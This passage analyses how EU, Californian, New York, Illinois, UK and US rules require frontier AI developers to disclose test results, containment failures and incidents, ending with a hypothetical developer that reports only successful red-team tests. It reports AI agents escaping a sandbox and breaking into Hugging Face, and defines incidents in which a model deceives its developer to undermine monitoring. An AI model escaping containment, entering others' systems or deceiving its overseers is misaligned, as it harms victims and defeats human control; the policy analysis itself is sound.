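Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a request, which could include leaving out messy test results that the Commission asked for. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

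The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and these connect a property more directly to its test. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The cybersecurity duty was written for attacks by outsiders, not for a model that tries to escape during training.

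### California: results, redactions and misleading statements

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have more duties.

California law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Much of the report is basic information, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). A large developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement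 by saying so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers that already publish this information in system cards comply by doing so.

These duties depend on how *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Containment matters for the last two categories. A leak that could expose one company's customer records would probably fall below the threshold.

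California's SB 53 bans developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk, as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. California Assembly staff list this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

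A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This resembles marking each gap where it occurs.

Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that these summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents.

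This split between public and confidential reports affects models that companies use only internally, because the public report is due when a developer makes a model available to others. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July break-in, so on this reading it would not have had to publish a transparency report about that model, however serious the risk.

### What counts as an incident in California

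Developers have to report only a narrow set of incidents. Mayer Brown (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved, but doesn't have to say which assumption failed.

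The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it was reportable would depend mainly on the category for deception, and it is debatable whether that category applies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposes a rule that would fit such a case better. Developers would have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security controls their models circumvent without authorisation, if the models then materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information. This rule would have covered the break-in, but Hugging Face would have learned nothing new from the notice because it detected the attack before OpenAI did.

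### From promises to audits

A large developer in California can also face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own framework, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but only if they are specific enough for others to tell whether the company has broken them.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, so a developer's own account is still the main evidence that it followed its framework.

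In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills about the people who do such audits. As Lehane describes them, SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules on auditors' registration, independence, transparency and accountability. Both were on their way to the governor when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September. Rules like these address who is fit to audit, but do not by themselves require developers to hire an auditor.

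Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which OpenAI also supports. An auditor who can see the records may find failed tests that the developer left out of its public account. How much this helps will depend on what the auditor has to examine and publish, as with audit opinions for cloud services.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amended version that is closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text does not require third-party audits but still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

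New York's basic transparency report contains almost nothing about safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists seven items that every frontier developer must disclose: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A developer could provide all seven without testing the model. Large developers have heavier duties, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment defines these developers by revenue instead of computing power.

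New York also bans false or misleading statements. According to the National Law Review, the wording before the amendment barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents under the Act. A ban on misleading omissions would restrict selective reporting much more than a ban on statements alone.

New York could still ask for more detail. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office could, for instance, try to standardise how developers report failed tests.

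### How OpenAI maps its practice to the rules

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. The document serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI's Model Reports for the EU correspond to its transparency reports in California. This overlap saves work, and readers in one place may benefit from a stricter rule in the other.

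OpenAI says it records some of what a good assurance case would contain. It documents why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It treats the result of a single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound. It says it will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident.

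OpenAI will also consider every six months whether reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exception for a forthcoming model is sensible for a company that releases models often, but readers may have to use an old report until the new model comes out, which could take more than a month if the launch is delayed.

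The framework is weaker on containment. Its risk process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. It therefore covers little of the training period, when developers rely most on isolation. Its main statement on isolation is that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outgoing traffic] by default." OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after the framework was published.

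In the same section, OpenAI writes that "independent assessments validate effectiveness" of its security. The assessments it lists include red-teaming, penetration tests, SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification. These are useful, but each supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's, and the framework doesn't report their results. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes only that it "may" ask outside experts to help with risk assessments.

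OpenAI's definition of severe harm also differs slightly from California's. OpenAI gives more than 50 fatalities as an example, while the statute counts both deaths and serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statutory threshold but not fit OpenAI's example. OpenAI's definition may still cover such an incident, because it introduces the example with "including".

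### Guidance that developers can ignore

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute set out its view of the practices that frontier developers most urgently need. It says AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. The institute hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

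Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A foreign government can also block access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the US government had blocked testing bodies abroad from such models, and that the institute has since resumed its tests.

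British ministers also plan to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that the plans contain no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers". Incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as a hospital whose systems an AI agent had entered.

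The AI Security Institute has disclosed more about its own mistakes than the law requires. It reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. It later published an update on the security of its test environment, describing the changes it had made and the work that remained. Developers could also report their remaining security work with almost no effort.

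In the United States, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that they concern significant actions that AI agents take without instruction and that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells agencies to use for AI.)

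The agencies say operators should test their controls with people and AI systems before relying on them, and work with independent auditors. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also invite developers to report control incidents and near misses to two government centres and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. A developer that followed all this guidance would report far more than California requires, including escapes that hurt nobody.

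In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies publicly agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

Congress may eventually replace some of these promises. Wiblin assessed the prospects on 1 December in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, after Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four more Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and about 40 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract such majorities, though he is less sure of it than of stronger protection for model weights.

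### Who must be told what

| Rule | Who receives the information | What and when | Must the developer name unproven properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | The AI Office; the public usually gets a summary | Model Report before release, with later updates | Partly: limits of mitigations, and conditions under which the justification would fail |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities and organisations that use the system | Documentation and instructions, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly: known circumstances that could lower the tested level of security |
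| California, transparency report | The public | By the time of release | No, but large developers must report the results of risk assessments |
| California, internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | No |
| California, critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services, or a public-safety authority in an emergency | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
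| New York | The public, and the state for incidents | Report by the time of release, from January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | An independent auditor | Annual audit, from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor must examine and report |
| US federal practices | Government centres and, where appropriate, the public | Control incidents and near misses | No duty |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | As the companies agree | No duty |
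| UK statement | Nobody | Nothing | No duty |

### A developer that reports only its successful tests

Suppose the imaginary developer is large enough for all of these laws to apply. Its red team opened two connections to the internet. Engineers fixed the cause, and five more days of attacks opened no others. The developer publishes only one sentence about the exercise: "Our engineers attacked the cluster for five days and opened no connection." The sentence is true, but it omits the two earlier connections. What follows is one interpretation of whether the developer has broken the law, not a court's.

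In California, the developer has to summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessment in its transparency report. If the test was part of that assessment, the summary could leave out a lot of detail, but leaving out the only two failures would be hard to defend.

The sentence may also be misleading, because readers would naturally take it to mean that nobody got out during the test. The developer could reply that the flaws no longer exist and that the sentence reasonably described the repaired cluster. This defence would be much stronger if the sentence began "After we fixed two flaws". Calling the omission a redaction wouldn't help either, because the developer is legally expected to describe what it has removed.

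If the developer published nothing about the boundary, its silence would not violate the ban on misleading statements, although it might still have failed to report a result. The ban would also not apply if the boundary had no bearing on catastrophic risk, but other laws might, such as those on deceptive advertising.

In the EU, a developer that left the failures out of its Model Report would depart from the Code and could no longer rely on it to show compliance with the Act. If the Commission asked for the test results and received only the favorable ones, the developer could be fined for giving an incomplete answer. The omission might never be discovered if nobody asked for the results.

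A sentence that reports test results selectively would not affect New York's basic report, which has no place for test results. A large developer would face greater legal exposure, especially if the law still treats a misleading omission like a misleading statement. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the full test report could notice what the sentence left out. The sentence would breach no British duty, and it would depart from the intent, but not the wording, of the federal practices and the White House accord.

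Regulators would struggle to detect omitted results from outside, because the published statement doesn't show that they exist. Someone on the red team would know about them, and California lets employees report violations to the attorney general. A law on misleading statements may depend heavily on such employees.

The shared services differ because the developer never tested them and so has no results to disclose. On this reading, it would comply with SB 53 if it published a complete and honest account of the tests it ran, even if it never mentioned the shared services. A duty to disclose results can also make a cautious lawyer wary of running a test that the system might fail. The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring evaluations of each systemic risk, but California mostly leaves the choice of tests to the developer's own framework. A developer can face a penalty for not testing every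 shared service if it promised to do so in its framework, but probably not if it promised only to test them "as appropriate".
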